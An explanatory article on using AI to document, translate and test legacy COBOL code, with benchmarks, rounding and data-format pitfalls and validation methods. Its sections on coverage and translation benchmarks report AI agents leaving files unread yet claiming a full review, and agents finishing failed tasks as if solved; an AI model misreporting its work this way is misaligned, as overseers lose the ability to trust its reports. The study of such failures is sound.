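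The agent's version omitted "greater than zero". With a wage index of 1, a claim for 10 units gets a rate of 142.91 under both versions, and a claim for 40 units fails the last condition under both. The versions differ only on a claim for zero units, where the original skips this calculation and the agent's version produces 142.91. Rosenbaum concludes that a migration based on the draft would overpay every such claim. That is true only if zero-unit claims reach the calculation. An earlier check might reject them, and a reader can't tell from these lines alone. A parser would have caught the omission either way, since it lists three conditions on the path and the draft contained two.

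Swimm has an interest in the result because it sells an alternative built on conventional program analysis. Its longer account shows that it tested Claude Code alongside that product. Swimm also removed the programs' extensive comments, on the grounds that real business code has none. Plenty of real code has comments, even if they are out of date, so the test was harder than many real projects. Newer models have since superseded Opus 4.6.

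Rosenbaum calls the problem architectural and says better prompts cannot fix it, which is right when an agent explores the code freely. But an engineer can write a short program that gives the model each paragraph on the parser's list in turn and records which ones have produced a rule. Rosenbaum himself recommends using AI to put the findings of conventional analysis into readable form. The test is therefore evidence against letting an agent choose what to read, but much weaker evidence against using a language model to draft rules.

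Repeating the extraction can expose some errors. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial system that treats differences between repeated runs as a sign of incomplete results. Short, well-organised text gives more consistent results than old code. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model read 90 paragraphs of written lending policy five times, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. However, comparing runs can't reveal something they all omit, as when all three of Swimm's runs left out the main payment paragraph.

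### Why other results look so much better

*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) reports scores of 86% to 92% for five AI systems that documented 200 COBOL programs. The scoring method and the choice of programs explain much of the gap between these scores and Swimm's. Progress in AI doesn't explain it, because the general-purpose models in *LegacyCodeBench* were older than the one Swimm tested.

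Half of the score measures whether the documentation's claims are true. Software extracts statements such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z" and runs the original program to test them. A real strength of this method is that it avoids asking one model to judge another. But this half is scored as the number of verified claims divided by the number of claims made, so a document that made ten true statements about a program with 100 rules could score 100%. A document with no testable claims gets no marks on this half, but a single claim avoids that penalty. Agreement with one test input also proves little. For example, a description of the hospice rule that left out its lower limit would pass a test with 10 units.

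Another 30% of the score measures coverage by comparing the document's wording with a list that conventional analysis extracted from the code. A sentence can match a rule closely even if it omits one of the rule's conditions. The last 20% rewards layout, readability and valid line references. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% for coverage, 78% for presentation and 91% for true claims. Its weighted total was therefore 0.3 × 96 + 0.2 × 78 + 0.5 × 91, or about 90%. None of these figures measures the share of rules that the model recovered completely.

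The programs were also smaller, between 300 and 5,000 lines, so even the longest was about the size of Swimm's shorter one. Many came from demonstration collections published by vendors, which may be tidier than the code a bank or agency runs. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) used AI to generate COBOL and then degrade it to look old, but experts still found the result too synthetic. For example, it lacked copybooks and closed its conditions with explicit markers, where real programs often rely on an easily misplaced full stop. The benchmark has no human baseline, and its data don't support its claim that specialised products clearly beat general models, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than AWS Transform, one of the two specialised systems.

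IBM's customer report *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes how APIS IT, which runs digital services for the Croatian government, used an early version of IBM's coding assistant on more than 36 undocumented mainframe jobs and an application in PL/I, an old business language. IBM reports "100% operator verified accuracy" for the documentation, which presumably means that operators accepted what they read. But an operator can confirm every sentence without noticing that a rule is missing, and IBM gives no count of rules, measure of omissions or description of the check.

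For the system without source code, the Thoughtworks team also confirmed that its specification was sufficient to build from. This is a more informative test, but it covered only one narrow slice of the system. In a separate Thoughtworks project, Jain, Dharwad and colleagues worked for a retailer on a million lines of ObjectStar, a language so rare that the available models had hardly learned it. They had to build a syntax tree, a structured map of the code, before AI could help. They then moved on to six million lines of COBOL, the size of the invented benefits system, and say that the knowledge of the retailer's staff was critical. The project shows that the method can be applied at this scale, but the team gives no figure for accuracy or coverage, so it is unclear how much the method missed.

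In an even larger project, the software company 8090 is extracting more than 100,000 rules from 18 million lines of Medicare claims code and tracing each to its source lines, according to its *Customer stories*. Tracing makes each rule quick to check, but at five minutes a rule, checking 100,000 would still take more than 8,000 hours. Checking the extracted rules also won't reveal missing ones, so someone must look for code that isn't linked to any rule.

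### Newer tests

Several teams have tested related skills since. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) tested models with questions about the same outpatient program that Swimm used. With four answers to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98.4% of the time on the shortest stretches of code. Without the choices it scored 62.3%, falling to 32% when the researchers gave it 512,000 tokens of code. Someone documenting a legacy system has no list of answers, so the lower scores are closer to the real task. The models are old by now, but the drop on longer code is a warning against the simplest remedy for poor coverage, which is giving the model all the code at once.

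In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026), experts checked AI summaries of code from an Amazon demonstration program that LegacyCodeBench also uses. They confirmed omissions in the summaries of 8 of 30 pieces of code (27%), mostly in error handling and unusual cases. The results cover those 30 pieces, but elsewhere the paper gives the sample as 100. The paper came partly from the IT services company Infosys, and the summaries were written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model. An automatic confidence score helped sort the summaries, and experts accepted 16 of the 17 that it rated highly. If nobody reviewed the highly rated summaries, the same error rate across 10,000 paragraphs of code would still leave hundreds of faulty descriptions uncorrected.

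*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most current evidence, and comes from a research organisation that doesn't sell legacy tools. The team asked 12 models to review collections of files that fitted easily within each model's context window. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. By that measure, Claude Opus 5, a successor to the model in Swimm's test, touched every file in 39 of 100 runs. In the other 61, its report disclosed the gap 25 times and claimed full coverage 36 times.

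The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. It is therefore very important to give the model the right lines, and a parser's list can do that. The drafts still need checking afterwards, because agents missed about 17% of the defects even when they had read all the relevant lines. Asking agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents improved coverage, but agents were no more honest in their reports on the reviews that stayed incomplete.

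The five demanding tasks were designed to provoke incomplete reading, and none involved COBOL, so the percentages don't apply to a benefits system. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had already concluded in *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) that language models show promise on legacy code but need human intervention and oversight. An independent repeat of Swimm's test with a current model, with and without a parser's list, would be more useful than any of these studies, and the two Medicare programs it would need are public.

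### Deciding when to stop

No team will understand six million lines completely, so the agency needs to decide in advance what it must know. It must know every program that runs, every file that leaves the system and who uses it, and every condition and constant that affects who receives money and how much. It must also know what happens when each batch job stops halfway and when the annual rate change takes place.

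For this part of the system, the team can stop when every paragraph on the parser's list has either a checked rule or a written reason for having none, and the rules account for every payment in a year of recordings. The team can see when either condition is unmet, which it couldn't tell from an agent's statement that it has finished.

The two experts can then check a small sample to estimate how often the drafts leave out a rule. Suppose they choose 60 payment paragraphs at random and write down the rules themselves before looking at the drafts. If the drafts include all of those rules, the experts can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all payment paragraphs have a rule missing from their drafts. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 paragraphs. The experts may miss the same rules as the model, so this check does not replace the recordings.

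Comparing two extractions gives another estimate, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one run finds 140 rules, a second finds 226, and 120 appear in both, the estimated total is 140 × 226 ÷ 120, or about 264. The runs found 246 different rules between them, so about 18 would still be missing. The formula assumes that the two runs miss rules independently, but two runs of the same model tend to miss the same ones, so the true number of missing rules is probably higher.

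The agency can leave other things unknown if it isolates them. Suppose a routine from 1987 calculates tax for pensioners who live abroad, and its source code is lost. The agency can keep the routine running unchanged if the agency knows every input and output and no other program uses the routine's files. If the routine also writes to the main claimant file, it isn't isolated, and the team has to find out what it writes there before replacing anything that reads the file.

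The team needs to learn what a rule does sooner than why it exists. For example, it can carry over the widows' exception unchanged while the exception's legal basis is still in doubt. Code that never ran during the year of recordings needs more caution, because it may handle rare events such as a leap day or a failed disk. The agency should keep such code until someone can say what would trigger it.

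## Translating old code with AI

Once the benefits agency has checked the rules of its heating supplement job, it can start building a Java version. The new program has to reproduce what the COBOL does, including details nobody chose, such as what happens to a fraction of a cent. Teams use AI for this in three ways. Some give a language model the old code and ask for new code, some have a model write new code from a recovered specification, and some convert the code with fixed rules and use a model to assist.

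### Three methods applied to one line of code

One line from the annual rate update shows how the methods differ. It multiplies each monthly payment by 0.0125, the year's increase of 1.25%, and puts the result in a field with two decimal places. For a payment of $1,237.20, the exact product is $15.465. COBOL drops decimal digits that don't fit unless the programmer wrote ROUNDED. This line omits it, so the old system stores $15.46.

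In direct translation, a model reads this line with its data definitions and writes the Java equivalent. The translation usually keeps the order of the steps, and often the names, so an engineer can compare the two versions side by side. But the model may round half up to $15.47 here, as a lot of financial software does, and truncate in the next program. *IRONPROOF* (2026), a paper on converting COBOL to Python, notes that language models give no formal guarantee that a translation means the same as the original. Java that reads well can also make reviewers less suspicious than they should be.

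In translation through a specification, one model describes the program's rules in English, such as "increase each payment by 1.25%", experts correct the text, and a model writes Java from it. The result can be much cleaner, because nobody has to carry over dead code or decades of patches, and the agency can change rules along the way. When the source code is missing, this may be the only practical method. However, the example sentence doesn't specify what to do with fractions of a cent, so the Java may handle them differently from the old code. The draft Medicare rule in Swimm's test had lost a condition. Java written from that draft would lack the condition too, and it would still pass any tests based on the same draft.

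A rule-based translator turns every COBOL store without the ROUNDED keyword into a truncation. If its rules are right, it preserves the arithmetic, data layouts and order of execution, along with every old bug. But the code becomes less readable, and IBM calls such line-by-line output "JOBOL", according to TechSpot's *IBM launches AI-powered Watsonx for translating COBOL programs into Java code*.

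AI can assist a rule-based translator at different points. *Enterprise scale COBOL to Java translation LLMs augmented with program analysis* describes IBM's translation product, in which conventional analysis designs the Java classes and each method's inputs and outputs, and a language model then translates the logic inside the methods. The structure is consistent, but the translation of the line about the 1.25% increase still depends on the model. In *IRONPROOF*, fixed rules translate the COBOL into Python, and a solver program tries to prove the two equivalent. If the solver finds an input on which they differ, a language model can repair the translation. The proof compares the Python with the tool's own representation of the COBOL, so it would not expose a mistake in that representation.

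For a job that decides payments, it is probably safest to use fixed rules first and a model afterwards. The agency could convert the supplement job by rule, confirm that the payments match, and then have a model tidy the Java one method at a time. Rerunning the comparison after every edit would show which edit changed a payment. A specification makes more sense where the agency wants to change the payment rules anyway.

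### Numbers that come out slightly different

OpenAI uses the rounding trap as its own example of how a migration can go wrong, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e COBOL*. In the invented system, about half of the products end in half a cent or more, so a translation that rounded half up would overpay by one cent on about half of all payments. That averages half a cent per payment, or about $50,000 a month over 10 million payments. If the average payment is around $1,237, the agency pays out about $12 billion a month, and the error is about 0.0004% of the total. An accountant who only checked that the old and new totals agreed to within 0.01% would miss it.

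A single test case can also miss the error. By default, Python's decimal module rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, so it turns 15.465 into 15.46, which happens to match the truncated COBOL result. For a payment of $1,238.00, the product is 15.475, which Python rounds to 15.48 and COBOL truncates to 15.47. A tester who tried only the first payment would conclude that the translation was right.

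Programs in Java and many other languages usually store fractions in binary floating point, which can only approximate most decimal fractions, including 0.0125. A product that should end in exactly half a cent may therefore come out slightly higher or lower. COBOL programs normally use fixed-point decimals, which hold such amounts exactly up to a declared number of digits. The translated program also needs a decimal type, with the same number of decimal places at each step as the original.

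COBOL can truncate in the middle of a calculation, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a claimant receives $100.00 a week and is owed three days. The old program divides by seven, stores the daily rate as $14.28, and multiplies by three to get $42.84. A model tidying the code might reasonably merge the two statements into one expression. The program then truncates only the final result, 42.857…, and pays $42.85. The payment has changed although the benefit rule has not, and most reviewers would call the new code an improvement.

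Truncation can also remove digits on the left, as in the field that turns a weekly amount of 1,012.50 into 12.50. Java's decimal type has no such limit, so a careless translation would pay the full amount. The full amount is very likely legally correct, but paying it is still a change in behaviour, and the agency should decide on it before the new program starts paying people.

IBM documents a case where the compiler version changes a result. A statement that converts text into a number displays 1573.6376 under version 4.2 of IBM's compiler, but 1573.6375999999999999 under versions 5 and 6. The conversion passes through a floating-point format that cannot hold the number exactly. If the next statement stored the result truncated to four decimal places, the newer versions would give 1573.6375. The team therefore has to find out which compiler built the live program, and with which settings,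 before treating any output as the one to match.

### Records and jumps with no Java equivalent

COBOL programs define their data down to the byte, and according to *IRONPROOF*, several of these definitions have no direct counterpart in most modern languages. Packed decimal, a common byte-level format, fits two digits into each byte and uses the last half-byte for the sign. A field with three digits before the decimal point and two after it stores 15.46 as three bytes, which in hexadecimal are 01 54 6C. The final C means the number is positive. No byte represents the decimal point, so a program that reads the file must already know where the point belongs. A program that assumes one decimal place reads 154.6.

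These bytes are easy to damage during a file transfer. Mainframes encode text in EBCDIC, an IBM character set, while most other computers use ASCII or an encoding based on it. In EBCDIC the byte 6C is a percent sign. If the transfer converts the whole record to ASCII, it replaces that byte with 25, the ASCII percent sign, and the amount no longer ends in a valid sign. The engineers have to convert the names and addresses but leave the packed amounts alone, which requires an exact map of every record.

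EBCDIC also sorts letters before digits, while ASCII sorts digits before letters. This matters because many batch jobs match two sorted files by reading both from the top and always advancing the one with the lower key. Suppose the old claimant file holds claims A100 and 2100 in that order, and a new program sorts the month's changes as 2100 and then A100. The Java job compares its first change, 2100, with the first claimant, A100. Because 2100 comes first in ASCII, the job treats it as missing from the claimant file and rejects the change. It then processes A100 correctly, so someone who only glanced at the output could think the job works.

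Overlapping definitions cause errors inside the translated program. A COBOL programmer can use REDEFINES to give the same bytes two descriptions, such as an eight-digit date and a separate year, month and day. When the program writes 20261031 as the date, the year also becomes 2026 because both names refer to the same memory. If a translator turns the date and year into separate Java variables, the year keeps its old value, and a later age calculation uses the wrong year.

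The order of execution can be just as hard to carry over. COBOL runs paragraphs in the order they are written unless an instruction diverts it, and GO TO jumps to a named paragraph. Suppose a paragraph checks a claimant's age and, for anyone under 80, jumps past the next paragraph, which adds a supplement. For everyone else, the program continues into the supplement paragraph. A model that turns each paragraph into a Java method has to add a call to the supplement method, because the COBOL has no such call to translate. If the model leaves it out, nobody aged 80 or over gets the supplement. Java has no GO TO, but a rule-based translator can reproduce every jump by numbering the paragraphs and running them from a loop that looks up which comes next. The resulting code has little visible structure to help a maintainer follow it.

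### Three benchmarks with very different results

Three tests of AI translation from 2026 come close to measuring how often a model falls into these traps. The best scores on them range from 42.5% to 97.9%.

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tested 12 combinations of models and agents on hundreds of tasks in six old languages (46% of the tasks were in COBOL). The agents had to fix bugs, write new functions or migrate code, and hidden tests checked their work. Many tasks contain the traps described above. In one, the agent must produce a settlement program for railway cars that reads EBCDIC files with packed decimal rates and writes three output files with exact record lengths.

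Pass rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%. The best COBOL score was 34.8%, and migration from COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked. In 97% of failures, the agent finished as if it had solved the task. In one payroll example, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made later totals wrong, yet the program ran normally and passed 24 of 29 tests. Agents did best at fixing Java bugs, because Java reports an error and the line that caused it, while a wrong COBOL field usually produces no message.

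Agents that are good at Java still failed to translate COBOL into it, so differences in data and arithmetic between the two languages seem a more likely cause of the failure than the target language. Tchourakov and two colleagues attribute the difficulty of migration to the target language, since agents handled Fortran-to-C++ fairly well. All three work for Factory, whose agent Droid took first place in their comparison, so an outside group should repeat it.

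The second test, *Code Migration* (2026) by the model evaluation company Vals AI, required models to rebuild each of 30 open-source command-line tools in four other languages, and 10 COBOL programs in Java. The models worked offline with the original program, and a separate checker gave zero to any submission that wrapped the old program or copied expected outputs. Each command-line migration then went through roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests. As of 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, passing 69.83% of hidden tests.

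The third is OpenAI's own test, published on 19 October 2026, which asks a model to migrate COBOL programs to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 97.9% of migrations with high reasoning effort, which lets the model work longer before answering, and 86.6% with low effort. A migration counted only if it passed every hidden test, according to Playtech's *GPT-6.1 Sol face un salt uriaș în programare*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.4% at low effort. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) notes that these results are not independent validation. Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) adds that outsiders could not yet check them.

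| | Legacy-Bench | Code Migration v1 | OpenAI's migration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Factory, which sells an agent | Vals AI, an evaluation company | OpenAI, which sells the models |
| Date | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Task | Fix, write or migrate code in six old languages | Rebuild 40 programs, 10 of them in COBOL | Migrate COBOL programs |
| Credit | Only if the result passes verification | In proportion to tests passed | Only if every test passes |
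| Best score | 42.5%, GPT-5.3-Codex | 69.83%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.9%, GPT-6.1 Sol |

OpenAI's MultiLangBench results, released at the same time, are easy to confuse with the migration score. The benchmark tests whether a model can write a database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages, compatible with the widely used database program SQLite. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average and 72.1% in COBOL, its weakest language, while GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 10.9% in COBOL. The COBOL scores measure how well a model writes new COBOL, which the benefits agency would need for maintaining its system but not for moving it to another language.

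A model can be much better at translating out of COBOL than into it. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specially on COBOL and tested it on small programming exercises. The model solved 83.9% of them when translating COBOL into Java and 34.9% when translating Java into COBOL. Of the Java programs it produced, 97.9% compiled, so about one in seven compiled but gave wrong results.

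### Why the scores disagree

Whether a benchmark gives partial credit can change a score greatly. Suppose a translated program has a 99% chance of passing each of 200 tests, independently. Its average score would be 99%, but its chance of passing all 200 would be about 13% (0.99^200). In Vals AI's analysis of the command-line tools, which seems to predate its newest entries, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of 120 migrations. Only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any of them completely, and it reproduced 6. Legacy-Bench counted the payroll program that passed 24 of 29 tests as a failure, but Vals AI's method would have given it 83%.

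Scoring can't explain OpenAI's high result, though, because OpenAI used the stricter method. The programs must differ too, and the Vals AI scores suggest how. The overall score gives the command-line tools three times the weight of COBOL, so the COBOL score can be calculated from the overall and command-line scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 69.8% on the tools and 69.83% overall, while GPT-5.5 scored only 36.9% on the tools and 45.16% overall. Both sets of scores imply about 70% on COBOL.

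The same calculation puts more than twenty models within a fraction of a point of 70%, and none noticeably higher. There were only ten COBOL programs, so the simplest explanation is that all these models got seven almost entirely right and scored zero on the other three, perhaps because those three had faulty tests. If this inference from the published numbers is right, the 70% is a poor measure of how well the best models translate COBOL. Kimi K3 came out at about 60% on COBOL but scored only 1.5% on the tools, so the COBOL programs must also have been much easier.

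Vals AI has since replaced the test with v1.1, which has revised test suites and a different harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Its *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 86.88%, Claude Opus 5.5 to 81.01% and GPT-6 Astra to 80.58%. The models were the same, so the gains of 13 to 17 points came from the way Vals AI tested them. Because Vals AI changed the harness and the tests together, the totals don't show how much each contributed. On Legacy-Bench, where the tasks stayed fixed, changing the agent software around a model changed Factory's scores by only 0.6 to 3.1 points.

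Legacy-Bench's results look so much worse partly because the programs in Vals AI's v1 are easy. GPT-5.4, which was tested on both, scored about 68% on v1's COBOL programs by the same arithmetic, but no model scored above 34.8% on COBOL in Legacy-Bench. Legacy-Bench's byte-exact files, packed decimals and harsher scoring probably explain the gap. Progress between April and October can't explain it, because the gap appears within a single model. At the other extreme, GPT-5.5 solved the one COBOL modernisation task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, in all five attempts.

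Newer models would presumably do better on Legacy-Bench as well. On the command-line tools, where Vals AI's v1 had no obvious ceiling, OpenAI's models rose from 23.8% with GPT-5.4 to 63.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The 42.5% on Legacy-Bench therefore probably understates what current models can do, but no one will know by how much until someone reruns the test.

OpenAI's jump from 5.4% to 86.6% between two models may come from fixing one repeated mistake, which can fail almost every program under all-or-nothing scoring. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to round where COBOL truncates, for example, a model that didn't would gain on nearly all the programs. The new models may also have been trained on similar programs, since OpenAI says it worked specifically on COBOL. Either change would help customers whose code resembles the test, but wouldn't guarantee the same result on code where different mistakes are likely.

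Even a 97.9% pass rate would leave many errors to find. Suppose the invented system consists of 2,000 programs of 3,000 lines each, and make the generous assumption that the same rate applies. About 42 programs would then fail at least one test, and the agency would know which ones only if it already had tests as good as OpenAI's. The other 1,958 could still contain errors that no test covers.

Generating the code, by contrast, costs little. On Vals AI's v1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $76 and took over three hours per migration, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $6.51 and scored less than five points lower. At Sonnet's price, translating all 2,000 programs once would cost about $152,000. The real programs may be harder, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of testing them. A buyer should therefore care more about how a vendor checks its translations than about what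 it charges for them.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All three tests evaluate programs outside any organisation that depends on them. Vals AI's COBOL programs include batch workflows and data that persists between runs, but they are test projects, some of which Vals AI built for the test. Tchourakov and colleagues acknowledge that Legacy-Bench only approximates the mainframe's job control, transaction software and hierarchical databases. None of the tests includes a live scheduler with hundreds of jobs, a database that other programs update at the same time, or a bank that relies on the order of records in a file.

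A translated program can produce the right output and still fail when it runs with the rest of the system. Suppose the old supplement job ends with code 4 on days when no claims are waiting, and the scheduler continues after a 4 but treats any other nonzero code as a fault. The Java version makes the same payments but ends with 1 on those days, so the scheduler stops the night's remaining jobs, including the main payment run. A benchmark that compares only the output files would miss this error.

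Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, distinguishes between batch and live work for a similar reason. It estimates that batch jobs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. An agent can run a batch job on its own machine and correct the new version until the outputs match. With live transaction systems, the agent has no isolated copy to run and no clean pairs of inputs and outputs to test against, and Cognition said in April 2026 that migrating them autonomously "remains out of reach". Models have improved since then, but an agent with a better model would still lack a test environment. According to Engadget, OpenAI says of its own results that production use still requires expert review and tests against the system's business rules and dependencies.

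### Evidence from real projects

Real projects include those surroundings but rarely produce clean measurements. US Customs and Border Protection has claimed that AI made its work on old code 40% faster, which could mean two things. A ten-month task would take six months if the time fell by 40%, but a little over seven if the team got 40% more done each month. The figure also leaves out how many errors reached the new system and how long people spent finding them.

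Any such percentage also depends on how long the work would have taken without AI, which organisations usually have to guess and vendors have an incentive to overestimate. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* finds it credible that the software company Asana used AI to move its interface tests from one testing tool to another in two weeks, because Airbnb made a similar move in six weeks in 2025 with weaker models. But the newsletter considers OpenAI's figure of $6 million for the same work without AI to be inflated, and suspects that it comes from a pessimistic estimate of how many tests one engineer could convert in a day.

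The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language is a more impressive case because Bun was large and widely used. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result. Anthropic's guide to large migrations, which refers readers to the Bun developer Jarred Sumner's account, says that before a team starts, it needs a set of tests that can assess the old and new code by the same standard. Tests written in the old language often call internal functions that won't exist in the new code, so the team first has to work out which tests it can reuse.

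Bun was well placed to meet that requirement. Bun runs JavaScript, so many of its tests can be JavaScript programs that work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. Its developers were also still there to say which behaviour was intended. The benefits agency has two experts, no such tests, and an old program whose mistakes may by now be the accepted interpretation of the law. It can use the same kind of model, but it would have to build its own way to check the translation, starting with the heating supplement and payments such as $1,237.20 and $1,238.00.

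## Checking that the new system behaves like the old one

The benefits agency now has a Java version of its heating supplement job and wants to know whether it pays every claimant the right amount. A tester can run the job on one claim and read the result, say $31.46, but needs some other way to determine whether that amount is correct. Such a method is called a test oracle.

Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates it with a function that identifies leap years. Anyone can run the function on 1900 and get "false", but only someone who knows that 1900 was not a leap year can tell whether that answer is right. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

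The agency could check the new program against a complete specification, but it doesn't have one. The law defines who qualifies for the supplement but not how to handle fractions of a cent. So the agency uses the old COBOL program as its reference. It can run any claim through that program and take the output as the expected result. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, describe a method of this kind that they developed at American Express. They point out that a match shows only that the new program is compatible with the old one. A perfect translation would also reproduce any errors in the old program.

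### Which bugs to keep

The American Express team uses the term "broken-as-usual" for behaviour that never met a product's original definition but has become part of the product over time. The safest default is to reproduce such behaviour first and correct it later. If programmers fix mistakes while they translate, someone has to investigate every difference between the two versions, because it could be a correction or a new fault. Ferenczi and colleagues therefore port a program unchanged, confirm that it matches the original, and then restructure it.

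A few bugs should be fixed even sooner. One is the three-digit field that turns a weekly amount of $1,012.50 into $12.50, because it withholds money that the law almost certainly grants. The agency could correct it in the COBOL first, so that the two versions would still have to agree on every claim. The accidental order of the payment file can stay, because the bank relies on it and keeping it harms nobody.

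If nobody dares to change the COBOL, the team can record an approved difference, which states exactly which claims it covers and what the Java should pay on them. The comparison program then checks for the approved amount, such as $1,012.50, on those claims and for the old amount on all others. The program should not ignore the field, because that would hide any other error in it.

Programmers can't settle these questions alone. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that engineers and users may disagree about which result is correct. In the benefits system, a lawyer has to say what the law requires and whether the agency owes back payments to everyone whose payment lost a digit.

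Once the agency approves a correction, testers can no longer use the old program to determine the right result for the claims the correction affects. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) lists four possible substitutes for a similar situation: results from an earlier version, a separate implementation of the same rules, relations that must hold between results, and a language model's assessment. Relations are often the easiest to check. For example, a claimant with a higher weekly entitlement should never receive less than one with a lower entitlement. The old program breaks this relation at $1,000, because it pays an entitlement of $999.99 in full but pays nothing for an entitlement of $1,000.00. A tester could find this bug without knowing the correct amount for either claimant.

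A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can also look for fields that are too small. The conversion tool in *IRONPROOF* found at least one possible overflow in 167 of 754 COBOL programs (22.1%). Many of these overflows may never happen, so the output is a list of places to ask the experts about. Because the solver could choose any input, it flagged a two-digit record counter even if the file never holds a hundred records.

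### Recorded answers

The methods for comparing the two versions differ mainly in how many inputs they can cover. A characterisation test covers a single input. For example, a tester runs the old rate update on a payment of $1,237.20 and saves the increase of $15.46 as the expected result, even if the law requires $15.47. An engineer can repeat the test in seconds after every change to the Java version. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) presents PANKTI, a tool that creates such tests automatically from what a program does in live use.

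Hand-picked tests cover the cases that somebody thought of. The agency can also replay the year of claims it recorded while documenting the system, and compare every output record from the old and new systems. Both systems need the same starting data and the same date, or a claimant who turned 80 last week will produce a false mismatch. The recordings also contain personal details. Replacing names with invented ones does no harm, but doing the same with birth dates could remove the unusual cases that make real data useful.

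The French AI company Mistral faced the oracle problem when it helped a European energy operator move a physics program from Fortran 77, a scientific computing language, to C++. The program's 40,000 lines simulated an underground reservoir, according to Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026). The program had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

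The new code also had a different structure. The Fortran code kept its data in memory shared by the whole program, and a typical routine looped over every cell of the simulated reservoir. The C++ version of the routine calculated one cell and left the loop to its caller. Reviewers could not compare the two line by line, so the team needed to compare their numerical results.

Mistral built the comparison software before letting agents translate any code. It added routines that saved the Fortran program's state at the end of a run and at intermediate points that the operator's engineers considered critical. A test program then loaded those saved values and compared them with the results of the new C++ module. In one example, the Fortran produced a gas density of 42.71834, which became the expected result for the C++. Intermediate values help because they show where two long calculations start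 to differ, which the final answer alone can't show.

Matching the old program's numbers did not guarantee good code. In the first attempt, agents worked alone for a week, one for each Fortran routine, and produced C++ that functioned but looked like Fortran in a new syntax. In the second, agents with separate roles planned, wrote, tested and reviewed each module. The code improved, but the agents got stuck on bugs with nobody to help. The team finally had a person run the agents module by module. Mistral sells these agents, which makes its admission that they needed a person somewhat more credible. Sfiligoi (2026), who converted a Fortran physics program of about 60,000 lines to C++ at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, also found tools based on language models inadequate on their own.

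Physics programs normally store numbers as binary fractions, so the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can come out as 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order of addition. Restructuring the code can change that order, so the team has to agree with the engineers on how large a difference matters. The benefits agency doesn't need to set a tolerance, because the payments from its two versions should match to the cent.

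### What a clean comparison can miss

Many teams have no recorded inputs they are allowed to use. In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent inputs instead, for a 33,429-line COBOL program at American Express. The agents looked for inputs that would reach parts of the program no earlier test had reached. Ordinary software replaced the databases and message queues with a list of prepared responses, so the COBOL and Java versions received the same answers in the same order. It then compared the two versions' behavior, including the final contents of the output files, the final values of the variables, and the sequence of calls to outside systems.

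The resulting 849 test cases ran 78.1% of the program's branches and 95.7% of its paragraphs. Comparing the two versions exposed 61 defects in the Java code, which the team fixed by correcting the program that generates it. The versions eventually agreed on all 849 cases, which many projects would have reported as a 100% match without checking further.

To measure how reliably a match indicates correct code, the team planted 450 defects in the Java, one at a time, and reran the relevant tests. The comparison detected 214 of them, or 47.6%. Some of the defects were in code that no test ran, but even when a test did run the altered code, the comparison detected only 54%. The detection rate varied greatly with the type of defect.

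| Planted defect | Reached by a test | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 100% |
| Deleted call to another paragraph | 40 | 100% |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 93% |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 68% |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 51% |
| Shifted overlapping field | 19 | 32% |
| Wrong position in a list, by one | 37 | 30% |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 29% |
| Wrong sign on a packed decimal | 37 | 16% |
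| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0% |

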